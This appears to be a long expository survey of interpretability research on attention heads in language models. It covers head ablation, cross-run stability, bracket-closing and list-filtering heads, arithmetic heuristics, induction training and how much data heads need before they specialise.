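Removing some heads makes a model better at a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters, using tests of arithmetic, coding, reading comprehension and common sense. They removed heads one at a time, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and then tried removing every combination of up to three of those. They chose the best combination on one set of questions and measured its effect on another, so they couldn't pick a combination that just happened to suit the test questions.

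Removing a few heads raised the score in all 12 pairs of model and task, by between 1.3 and 13.1 points. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where SmolLM3, a small open model, went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Removing heads can't add an ability, so the intact model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it got wrong, but the removed heads were interfering.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed how training could produce such a head. They studied a toy model with three heads and two tasks that disagree about one of the inputs, a number *U* that is either 1 or −1. Suppose the correct answer to task A ignores *U*, while the correct answer to task B includes 2*U*. The model has to treat *U* the same way in both tasks, so the best compromise is to include *U* once. This gives an average squared error of 1 on each task. They prove that if the weights start out small and random, training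 concentrates the contribution from *U* in a single head. In four out of nine cases, that head carries neither of the other two inputs. Removing it then has this effect:

| | Error on task A | Error on task B |
|---|---|---|
| All three heads | 1 | 1 |
| Without the head that carries *U* | 0 | 4 |

This head contains something that task B needs, and the model is worse overall without it, so it would be odd to say that the head contains an inability to do task A. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this explains the gains in the language models, where the heads they removed could have been harmful for other reasons.

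### Do the same heads appear in every training run?

If an ability belonged to particular heads, we might expect models with the same design and training data to develop similar heads for it. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tests this on ten versions of Pythia-160m, a model with 144 heads. The versions differ only in the random numbers used in training, and all of them find the indirect object correctly 91 to 99% of the time. The paper looks for the smallest set of heads that is enough to carry the answer on at least 90% of prompts:

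| Heads needed | Training runs |
|---|---|
| One | 2 |
| Two | 4 |
| Three | 3 |
| Five (the smallest set found) | 1 |

The best single head was enough on 99.4% of prompts in one run but only 23.6% in another. Someone could therefore reasonably conclude either that one head carries the answer or that the job is spread out, depending on which model they studied. The number of heads also depends on the task. For choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, or a pronoun of the right gender, the search found sets of two to four heads, but for induction it found none with fewer than twelve.

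Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, covering 26 designs of small GPT-like models and training most of them 50 times. They matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run, and scored the match from 0 to 1. In an eight-layer model, the average score was close to 1 in the first layer but fell to about 0.7 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the hardest heads to match were generally in the middle layers. The score is based only on where heads attend, so it doesn't show whether matched heads write similar information.

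Bali and colleagues ablated each head and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, ablating the heads that were hard to match across runs tended to hurt prediction more than ablating their neighbours, although the correlations were weak. Adding weight decay during training, which keeps weights from growing too large, made the heads of the deeper models more alike across runs while barely changing how well the models predicted text.

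*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that previous-token heads tend to appear after about 1,000 training steps in every run of a model, but not always in the same place. A claim that the model has a previous-token head may therefore hold for other runs even if the claim that it is head 4.11 doesn't.

Bali and colleagues also compared the residual streams of different runs and found them considerably more alike than the heads were. They used a different measure of similarity for the residual streams, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But we would expect this result if heads can divide a job in different ways and still produce much the same total.

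## Do any heads work across a wide range of inputs?

Some heads give the right output on a much wider range of inputs than most. The best examples come from two 2025 studies, one on closing brackets in code and the other on picking items out of a list. Whether these heads are "general" depends on what we mean by the word:

- A head is general over inputs if it does one task correctly across all the cases that the task covers.
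- It is general over tasks if it contributes to many different tasks.
- It is self-contained if it can do a task without other components doing most of the work first.

A head can have one of these properties and lack the others. The head that finds a majority by attending equally to every bit is self-contained and works on lists of any length, but it does only one task. Head 1.29 in Llama 3.1 8B is general over tasks, since the model fails at both maths and coding without it, but this doesn't show that the head computes any answers. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) calls a few heads in translation models "general-purpose" because they help with different grammatical phenomena in different languages, but it doesn't establish what they contribute.

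A head may also seem broad only because it does many small jobs. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts attention into twelve types by where the attended token is, such as the previous token or the token that induction would copy. The median head's most common type accounted for less than a quarter of its attention, not counting tokens that only absorb unused attention.

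### A head that closes brackets

Language models sometimes write the wrong number of closing brackets. To find out why, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All seven have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose the right token. This gave the researchers four sub-tasks. The scores below are for CodeLlama-7b, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code:

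| Code so far | Correct next token | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| print(819 | ) | 99% |
| print(str(819 | )) | 100% |
| print(str(str(819 | ))) | 98% |
| print(str(str(str(819 | )))) | 87% |

Rai and colleagues scored each head by applying direct logit attribution to its output at the last position. A head counted as correct on a prompt if it raised the logit of the correct bracket token more than those of the other three. They called a head accurate on a sub-task if it was correct on at least 70% of the prompts.

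Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate on one sub-task, six on two, none on three and one on all four. The other 990 weren't accurate on any. Head 30.0, the one accurate on all four, scored almost 100% on each, while the whole model averaged 96%. No other head in the seven models was accurate on all four, and only one, in GPT-2 XL, was accurate on three.

A head can pass one sub-task without responding to the code it is given. For example, a head that always raises ")" the most would score 100% on the first sub-task and 0% on the others. Head 30.0 can't be doing this, because its output has to change with the number of open brackets.

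No MLP neuron passed more than two sub-tasks, because a neuron, unlike a head, can only add or subtract the same vector. For example, one neuron in CodeLlama subtracts its vector when the code needs one closing bracket, which raises the score of ")". When the code needs four, it adds the vector, which raises the score of "))))" but also of ")))".

### How narrow heads drown out a broad one

A model can still make mistakes when one of its heads gets almost every case right, because it adds up the outputs of all its heads. Many heads that each weakly promote a wrong token can together outweigh the good one. Rai and colleagues found that most heads often fail to promote the right token, and that none had high precision, which would mean promoting a bracket token only when it is correct.

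Suppose that the code needs four brackets. One broad head favours the right token, and twelve narrow heads each add 0.1 to the wrong one. With these invented numbers, the model gets the answer wrong, but multiplying the broad head's output by 1.5 corrects it:

| | ")))" | "))))" |
|---|---|---|
| Broad head | 2 | 3 |
| Twelve narrow heads | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3 |
| Total with the broad head strengthened | 4.2 | 4.5 |

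Rai and colleagues did something similar in the real models. They ranked heads by how many sub-tasks they passed and how reliably they promoted the right tokens, then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by between 1.1 and 2. GPT-2 XL had scored 0% on the three-bracket and four-bracket prompts. Strengthening ten heads raised both scores to about 100%. Strengthening 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on all four sub-tasks, except that GPT-2 small fell short on four brackets, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

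The change did little harm to performance on other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, strengthening 20 heads lowered CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9% but raised Pythia-6.9b's from 10.4% to 11.0% and Llama 2's from 11.6% to 17.1%. Strengthening more than 20 heads slightly lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia.

These gains didn't require a head as broad as 30.0. GPT-2 XL has no head that passes all four sub-tasks, but more than a dozen of its heads passed the four-bracket sub-task, on which the full model scored 0%. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two sets of four heads, with no head in common, brought accuracy to about 100%. The models therefore had several heads that could supply the right answer, most of them on only some of the sub-tasks.

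Strengthening heads can't supply an answer that no component provides. When Rai and colleagues tried the method on arithmetic, Pythia-6.9b's multiplication score rose from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL's addition score stayed at 0%.

### How general is the bracket head?

The evidence that head 30.0 works across a wide range of inputs comes from one template. Every prompt asks the model to print a number with zero to three copies of "str(" around it, and otherwise only the number varies. None of the code contains a bracket that has already been closed, so a head that only counts opening brackets would succeed on every prompt. It would fail on "print(len(name) + max(a, b", where three brackets have been opened but only two are still open. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may make the strengthening method look more effective than it is.

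The comparison with the whole model also favours the head. The head counted as correct if it raised the right bracket token more than the other three, even if it raised "the" more than any bracket. The model had to rank the right bracket above every other token in its vocabulary. So the result doesn't mean that replacing the model with this head would produce better code.

There is also no evidence that the head is self-contained. It is in the second-to-last of 32 layers, so it reads a stream that 30 earlier layers have written to, and its attention pattern suggests that it depends on them. It attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open, which is "print" in these prompts. The causal mask keeps information about later tokens out of that position, so the stream at "print" is the same whether one bracket or four will follow. The information the head copies from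 there therefore favours the same bracket token in every sub-task.

The difference between the sub-tasks must therefore come from what the head reads at other positions, or from how it weights those positions against "print". In either case, it could be using a count computed by earlier layers. Rai and colleagues looked only at components that write directly to the final logits, and didn't trace where the count comes from.

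One of their experiments shows how much the last heads depend on their inputs. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening the ten best heads gave about 100% accuracy on four brackets. When the researchers also strengthened five heads at earlier positions, which can affect the answer only through later components, accuracy fell to 4%.

### Heads that filter a list

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that can pick items from a list by many different criteria. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a list such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked for the fruit. At the end of the prompt, certain heads in the middle layers attended to "Peach". If the prompt asked for a vehicle, the same heads attended to a vehicle.

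Attention alone doesn't show that these heads do the filtering, because an earlier layer could have marked the answer already. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore moved the heads' queries from one prompt to another:

1. They ran the model on "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance. Find the fruit." and saved the heads' queries at the end of the prompt.
2. They ran it on "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone. Find the vehicle." The heads attended to "Scooter".
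3. They ran the second prompt again with the saved queries in place of the heads' own. The heads now attended to "Peach".

The keys and values in the last run still came from the second list, so the saved queries could have carried either something like "is a fruit" or the answer "Cherry", which resembles "Peach" more than it resembles "Scooter". To rule out the second explanation, the researchers saved queries from prompts whose lists contained nothing that fitted the question. Moving these queries still made the model choose the intended item 80% of the time.

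The keys contain the information about each item. When the researchers also swapped the keys of the intended item and an unrelated one, the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model choose a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

Changing one head's query was often too weak to change the model's answer, because the other filter heads' queries still matched vehicles and backup heads could counteract the change. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained an on/off switch for each of the model's 5,120 heads to find a small group whose queries, changed together, would change the answer. They found 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. A group of heads therefore does the filtering, even though individual heads such as 35.19 show the same attention pattern.

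They chose the 79 heads using only questions about types of object, then tested them on other criteria. The score is the share of prompts on which the moved queries made the model prefer the intended item to everything else in the list:

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 |
| The country a landmark is in | 0.576 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 |
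| Rhyme | 0.041 |

Random heads scored zero, so even 0.504 is a substantial effect. The model answers about 99% of the nationality questions correctly, so it must often find the answer in a way these queries don't control.

Part of the difficulty with nationality comes from the earlier layers. A filter head can match its query only against information already in the stream at each name. When the researchers put "Recall the nationality of these people:" before the list, the score rose from 0.504 to 0.625. A similar line about landmarks raised the landmark score from 0.576 to 0.670. The heads therefore depend on earlier layers to look up the facts they compare.

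The heads fail on rhymes, and they also didn't show their usual attention pattern in examples that involved counting letters or alphabetical order, so they seem to filter by meaning and not by sound or spelling. This limit is specific to these heads, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has an induction head that matches rhymes.

### The same heads in other languages and tasks

The researchers repeated the experiment in Google's Gemma 2 27B with English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Queries saved from a prompt in any of these languages worked in all the others, with scores from 0.76 to 0.85. The score for English alone was 0.82. Putting the list in bullet points instead of on one line also made little difference.

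For transfer between tasks, Sen Sharma and colleagues used six tasks that all seem to require filtering. The heads they found with one selection task generally worked for the other selection tasks too, but not for counting. They also looked for the heads that each task uses and disabled them by making the end of the prompt attend only to the first token. Llama 3.3 70B had answered all the test questions correctly before this:

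| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% |
| Give its letter in a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% |

Disabling the same number of random heads left accuracy above 97% on every task. The filter heads are therefore necessary for most of the selection questions, though this doesn't show that they are sufficient. They are much less important for counting and for checking whether a match exists, although a programmer might write both using the same filter. We couldn't have predicted this limit on their generality from the description "filters a list".

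The filter heads are mostly different from the function-vector heads, which carry information about a task from examples in the prompt. Only seven of the 79 were among the top 79 function-vector heads. Moving the queries of the function-vector heads almost never changed which item the model chose, though disabling those heads lowered the model's accuracy to 88%.

The filter heads may also work outside short lists. In a few examples, the researchers gave the model a paragraph that mixed true and false sentences and asked which were false. The heads attended to the ends of the false sentences, such as one claiming that Christopher Nolan directed *E.T.* In this, they resemble the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to attend to whatever content is relevant. But the researchers didn't measure how much of the heads' behaviour on ordinary text is explained by filtering.

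### What changes when the question comes first

In all the experiments above, the question came after the list. When the question comes first, moving the filter heads' queries between prompts has almost no effect. The score in Gemma falls from 0.824 to 0.055, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found a similar drop in Llama. Both models still answer about 99% of the questions correctly.

The causal mask makes a second method possible. If "Peach" comes before the question, the model processes it without any information about the question, so it has to compare the items with the criterion at the end. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store a flag on the ones that match. At the end of the prompt, it only has to find the flag.

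To test for these flags, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at each item with its state for the same word in neutral text. This kept the meaning of a word such as "Peach" but removed anything the model had stored about whether it fitted the question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but was still 96% when it came last. In another experiment, they gave the flag to a different item, and the model chose that item when the question came first.

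The model can use the two methods together. When the researchers saved queries from question-first prompts and used them in prompts with the question at the end, the queries still had some effect, scoring about 0.4 in Llama. The filter heads evidently receive some information about the criterion in both cases, but the model relies mainly on the flags when it has them.

The model has at least two mechanisms for picking an item out of a list, though a user would see one general ability. The order of the prompt determines which mechanism the model mainly uses. The filter heads work across many criteria and languages, but reordering the prompt can make them nearly irrelevant even when the answer stays the same.

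Sen Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in all four of the Llama and Gemma models they studied. In the two smaller models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, the heads transferred less well between tasks. The researchers suspect that heads in smaller models have to do more jobs at once. They caution that their fixed prompt templates may have favoured one mechanism over others.

### An earlier mixture of broad and narrow heads

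In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already found broad and narrow heads working together in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They studied how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, and left aside how it knows the answer. Just 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter.

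Some of these were "single-letter" heads, which mostly attend to one fixed letter regardless of which answer is right. A head that always attends to "B" can't choose the right answer by itself. The label "B" comes before the text of option B, so the residual stream at that position can't contain information about whether that option is correct. "D" is a partial exception, because the model has already read the other three options and could have inferred that none of them is right. Lieberum and colleagues note that several single-letter heads might still implement a general method together, through attention superposition.

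Other heads, called "correct-letter" heads, work whichever of the four options is correct. They attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and copy it. However, they depend on earlier heads to identify the correct option. These earlier heads attend to the text of the right answer and move information about it to the end of the prompt, where it becomes part of the correct-letter heads' queries.

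Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the correct-letter heads pick out "the Nth item in a list". They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on the original questions, and they then changed the format to see what those dimensions represent. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made little difference. With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did badly and the correct-letter heads seemed not to contribute. In a few cases the researchers checked, the heads gave almost no attention to the numbers, although the value vectors there seemed intact. The heads apparently combine a general feature for an item's place in a list with a narrower one for the letters A to D.

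## Does training on a task produce one general mechanism?

Success at a task can hide more than one mechanism, as it did when Llama 3.3 70B picked items out of lists. The narrowness of heads suggests a broader argument about what training produces:

1. A single head does very little.
2. A capability therefore needs many heads and MLP layers working together.
3. Training adjusts these components to lower the loss on the training data. It doesn't reward them for handling cases that the data never include.
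4. So a model can succeed at a task without having learned a mechanism that works across the task's whole range.

The conclusion is right, but it depends almost entirely on the third step and would hold even for a network without attention heads. The argument doesn't support the stronger conclusion that mechanisms made of narrow heads must themselves be narrow.

Suppose that each component of a circuit can only compute the XOR of two bits. The circuit can still find the parity of eight bits in three rounds, by combining neighbouring pairs each time:

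| Round | Values |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

The final 0 is correct because four of the bits are 1. Ten rounds are enough for any string of 1,024 bits, although no component combines more than two values. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes a similar theorem for a class of machines that track a state, such as "odd so far", as they read a sequence. A transformer can simulate any of these machines with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

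Equally simple parts could also memorise the answers to a few thousand training strings. We have to test the whole circuit to find out which kind a model has learned.

### Modular arithmetic with few or many training tasks

In *Learning to grok* (2024), He, Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers on rules of the form

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29$$

where "mod 29" means taking the remainder after division by 29. Each choice of *a* and *b* is a separate task, which gives 29 × 29 = 841 tasks. The model never sees *a* or *b*. It gets examples of *x*, *y* and *z*, and has to predict *z* for a new *x* and *y*.

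Six-layer models trained on few tasks could learn to recognise which of those tasks a prompt came from. With enough training examples, they also answered new questions from the same tasks, but they failed on tasks with a new *a* and *b*. Models trained on at least 256 tasks could solve new tasks too. They got worse at the training tasks, which suggests they had stopped relying on a memorised list of them.

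The models that handled new tasks used two methods. Suppose that *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, and the prompt contains two examples:

| *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |

If the question is (8, 2), which is twice the first example, the model can double that example's answer to get 22. He, Doshi and colleagues call this ratio matching. It doesn't work for (5, 3), which isn't a multiple of either example. The second method, modular regression, combines examples. Since (5, 3) is the sum of the two examples, the model can add their answers to get 11 + 8 = 19.

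Four-layer models used ratio matching when the prompt had few examples and modular regression when it had many. Two-layer models seemed to use only ratio matching. Ratio matching can answer 29 of the 841 possible questions from one example, and we would expect it to cover about 65% of them with 31 random examples. A two-layer model can therefore get many questions right on tasks it has never seen, even though its method doesn't cover many others.

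The heads in these models have narrow roles. In the two-layer model, one first-layer head attends only to the current token and the two before it, and represents the numbers in a form that makes multiplication easy. A second-layer head attends to earlier examples, and the MLP layers do the multiplication. In models that had trained on fewer tasks and couldn't solve new ones, the corresponding first-layer heads were less orderly and had less clear roles.

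A general method doesn't always last as training continues. In six-layer models trained on 256 tasks, the ability to solve new tasks appeared and then faded, but it remained in those trained on 512 tasks.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives two reasons why more varied data can favour a general solution. First, memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, while the general circuit takes about as long to form, so it can form first. Second, above another threshold in the number of tasks, the model can't store and retrieve them all. Larger models have more room to memorise, which may explain why He, Doshi and colleagues found that they were more likely to return to it.

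How much the training tasks differ matters as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studied linear rules that correspond to directions on a sphere, and varied how much of the sphere the training rules covered. Models learned a solution that worked over the whole sphere only when the angle measuring this coverage exceeded about 120 degrees. Training on fewer, more varied tasks may therefore prepare a model better for a new task than training on a thousand similar ones.

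Even above such a threshold, a model may not settle on one solution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compared a model's outputs during training with those of an ideal memorising solution and an ideal general one. In some cases, the outputs kept moving closer to both.

### Several rules that work on new groups

A collection of separate rules can also generalise well. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two members into a third and obeys certain laws. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Each prompt lists facts such as "ab=c" and ends with an incomplete one. The letters' meanings change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise a table of answers.

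The researchers guessed five rules the model might use and wrote prompts to test each one. With 50 facts in the prompt, it scored:

| Rule for completing "ab=" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the answer if "ab=c" appeared earlier | 100% |
| Copy the answer from "ba=c" | 98% |
| If "ad=d" shows that *a* changes nothing, answer "b" | 99% |
| Rule out answers that other facts with *a* on the left or *b* on the right have used up | 97% |
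| Chain several facts together using (xy)z = x(yz) | 60% |

Head 3.6 does most of the copying for the first two rules. The second rule is valid only for groups in which the order of the letters doesn't matter. Head 3.6 promotes the token it attends to more than 97% of the time, even when that token is the wrong answer.

The model had trained on 11 groups, but it was nearly perfect on eight-member groups it had never seen. This makes sense, because most of these rules hold in every group. The model had several mechanisms instead of one, and together they covered far more than the training cases.

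The five rules probably don't explain everything the model does. On prompts where copying was impossible, the model averaged 87% accuracy. Programs implementing the third and fourth rules could solve 68% of these prompts, and a program for the fifth could solve another 17%. But the model is poor at the fifth rule, so it may have another way of solving part of that 17%.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

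Large language models also seem to use many rules for ordinary arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, on questions such as "226 − 68 =". They mostly describe the 8B model, tested on numbers up to 1,000, each a single token.

Only a few heads matter much for these arithmetic questions. Each copies information from one of the two numbers, or from the operator, to the end of the prompt. MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. The heads would copy the same information even if those layers used an exact algorithm, so we can't infer how general the model's arithmetic is from the heads' narrow role.

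About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLP layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many respond to a simple pattern. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to numbers in a certain range, or to numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern, and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

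Three invented rules show how such neurons could find the answer to 226 − 68:

| Rule | Numbers that fit this rule and those above it |
|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| It ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| It leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 | 158 |

To test whether the model needs these rules, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on questions that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on questions that didn't fit it. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules also supported the right answer.

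On average, more neurons had rules that should have applied to the questions the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes don't seem to come from a shortage of rules. But on the questions it got wrong, those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer. A neuron for even numbers, for example, might respond to most of them but miss 226.

Partial rules can be exact. The remainders after dividing by 7, 11 and 13 together identify every whole number from 0 to 1,000, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. We can also work out the remainder of a sum from the remainders of the numbers added. Neurons that handled these remainders perfectly could therefore add without error as long as the total was no more than 1,000. The rules in Llama 3 don't achieve this because they are unreliable and aren't guaranteed to cover every case.

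Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier mechanism that the rules might have replaced. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually. They already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest stage when it did arithmetic reasonably well, about a sixth of the way through training. The researchers found no sign of a later switch to an exact algorithm.

This evidence has limits. People chose the types of rule, and a neuron counted as following a rule if the cases that activated it most overlapped enough with the cases the rule predicts. Also, models that split numbers into single digits might learn a method closer to the one taught in schools.

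Later work suggests that the rules are not strictly tied to one format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations written as equations, Python code and word problems. They found a set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When Llama 3 8B solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

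The copied activity came from a run on the same two numbers, so it probably already contained much of the answer. The experiment shows that the same neurons can produce the answer in different formats, but it doesn't explain why the model failed. For instance, the heads may have brought the wrong number to the end of a word problem. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier research in which the heads that deliver numbers for simple sums weren't enough for word problems or code.

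Researchers still disagree about how language models do arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts the work on heuristics with studies that found more structured methods, such as separate pathways for different digits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and structured methods could coexist in one model.

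### More practice at induction

If a general ability depended on one known mechanism, we might be able to improve the ability by training the mechanism directly. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this with induction heads and in-context learning. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and models of the same sizes on the same kind of text with short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens, repeated once. The chance of inserting an exercise before a passage started at 50% and fell steadily to zero during training. All models of a given size used the same compute.

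The exercises didn't reliably improve in-context learning. On 14 standard tests, models trained with and without them scored about the same. On 19 simple tasks that the models had to infer from ten examples, the largest model did best when it had trained only on ordinary text. The exercises also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, perhaps because they replaced some of it in training.

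Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction head in each layer. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks, with the effect of removing the same number of random heads in brackets:

| Model size | Ordinary text only | With copying exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 (+17.0) | −4.9 (+7.3) |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 (−4.2) | −10.3 (+3.8) |
| 1 billion | −19.5 (−4.0) | −14.5 (−2.6) |

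Models trained only on ordinary text depended more on their strongest induction heads than models that also trained on the exercises. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created several induction heads that could substitute for one another. They conclude that training a model to develop a mechanism doesn't mean the model will rely on it.

The figures are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model improved its score by 17%. The exercises clearly strengthened induction only at the two smaller sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained without them had earlier and stronger induction heads, so this comparison is weak evidence of what extra induction would do in larger models. The result still fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that inferring a task from examples depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads.

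### The same heads in two strategies

A model can change its strategy while keeping many of the same heads. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters, then another drawing of one of them for the model to label. Each character had the same label throughout training.

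The model could solve this by finding the matching character in the prompt and copying its label, as an induction circuit would. It could also memorise which label belongs to each character and pick that label from the two in the prompt. To find out which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels. If "A" had always had the label 24 and "B" the label 25, the test prompt would be "A 25, B 24, A". Copying from the prompt gives 25, while using the memorised label gives 24.

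Early in training, the model mostly gave the first answer, and by the end it gave the second. The second strategy works only on characters seen in training, so the model had moved from a more general method to a narrower one while still doing well on its training task.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. In both strategies, they attended to a label and copied it. The change came from the first layer, whose heads at first moved information from each character to the label after it and later attended mainly to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved much as they had before. Someone who found the copying heads in the second layer couldn't have told which strategy the model was using.

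The two strategies competed for the first layer but helped each other through the second. When the researchers shuffled the labels in every prompt, so that only the first strategy could work, a new model made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a model that had finished learning the second strategy. They call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition".

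A small change to the data made the model keep using the more general strategy, which relies on the labels in the prompt. The researchers replaced the matching character in the prompt with an exact copy of the drawing to be labelled, which made matching easier. In a 12-layer model, the strategy also showed no sign of fading by the end of training.

### How much data heads need before they specialise

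The amount of data also affects whether heads specialise. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models from scratch on datasets of different sizes. They measured how often a model's best head attended between a word and the word it depends on grammatically. This rate rose sharply over a range of dataset sizes, and the models' errors changed abruptly in the same range.

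To explain this, they analysed a much simpler model. It receives a sequence $X$ of tokens that are all random noise except one, which also carries a signal, and it has to output that token. Each of its $H$ heads has one learned vector $k_h$ of length $D$, and the model averages what the heads retrieve:

$$f(X) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X k_h}{\sqrt{D}}\right)^{\top} X$$

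In one version, part of the signal is positive in some sequences and negative in others. Suppose there are three tokens, and a head that responds to the positive form gives the right token a score of 4 when that part is positive and −4 when it is negative, while the other two tokens always score 0. The right token then gets 96% of the head's attention in the first case and 1% in the second. If a second head responds to the negative form in the same way, the two heads' average attention to the right token is about 49% in both cases, compared with 33% if they attended equally to every token.

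Catteau and colleagues show that the heads learn this division of labour only once the ratio of training sequences to $D$ reaches a critical value, after which the error on new data starts to fall faster. When signals differ in strength, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data for each weaker one.

Heads can also become different without specialising usefully. If training only weakly penalises large weights, there is a range of dataset sizes in which the two heads fit different chance patterns in the training data, and neither has learned the part of the signal that changes sign. Different attention patterns are therefore not enough to show that heads have useful functions.

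In this model, two heads that each cover half the cases do better on new data than two identical ones, so narrower heads help the model as a whole generalise. The mathematics relies on an assumption from statistical physics that Catteau and colleagues haven't proved for this case, although their simulations agree with it. The experiments with BERT show a similar pattern but can't establish that the same theory explains it.

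### Telling a general mechanism from a patchwork

A test of generality needs new kinds of input, not just new examples of familiar kinds. The modular-arithmetic models trained on few tasks could answer new questions from those tasks, so an ordinary test set would have made them look general. The bracket head in CodeLlama passed every version of a single template, which leaves much of real code untested.

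To test whether a proposed mechanism is general, it helps to hold out different data for each of its steps. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a model that had learned to label characters from the prompt alone. They tested its matching on 100 characters it had never seen, and its copying on pairs of labels that had never occurred together. The model did very well on both tests, as we would expect from a general match-and-copy circuit.

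Researchers can't tell from good answers on new inputs how the model produced them, so they also need to intervene on the model, but removing one component at a time can be misleading. In the same model, removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off.

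Finding a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour on the whole task isn't enough either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed addition questions with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that explained both. They scored circuits so that 1 means matching the full model and 0 means doing no better than with the circuit disabled:

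| Circuit found using | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

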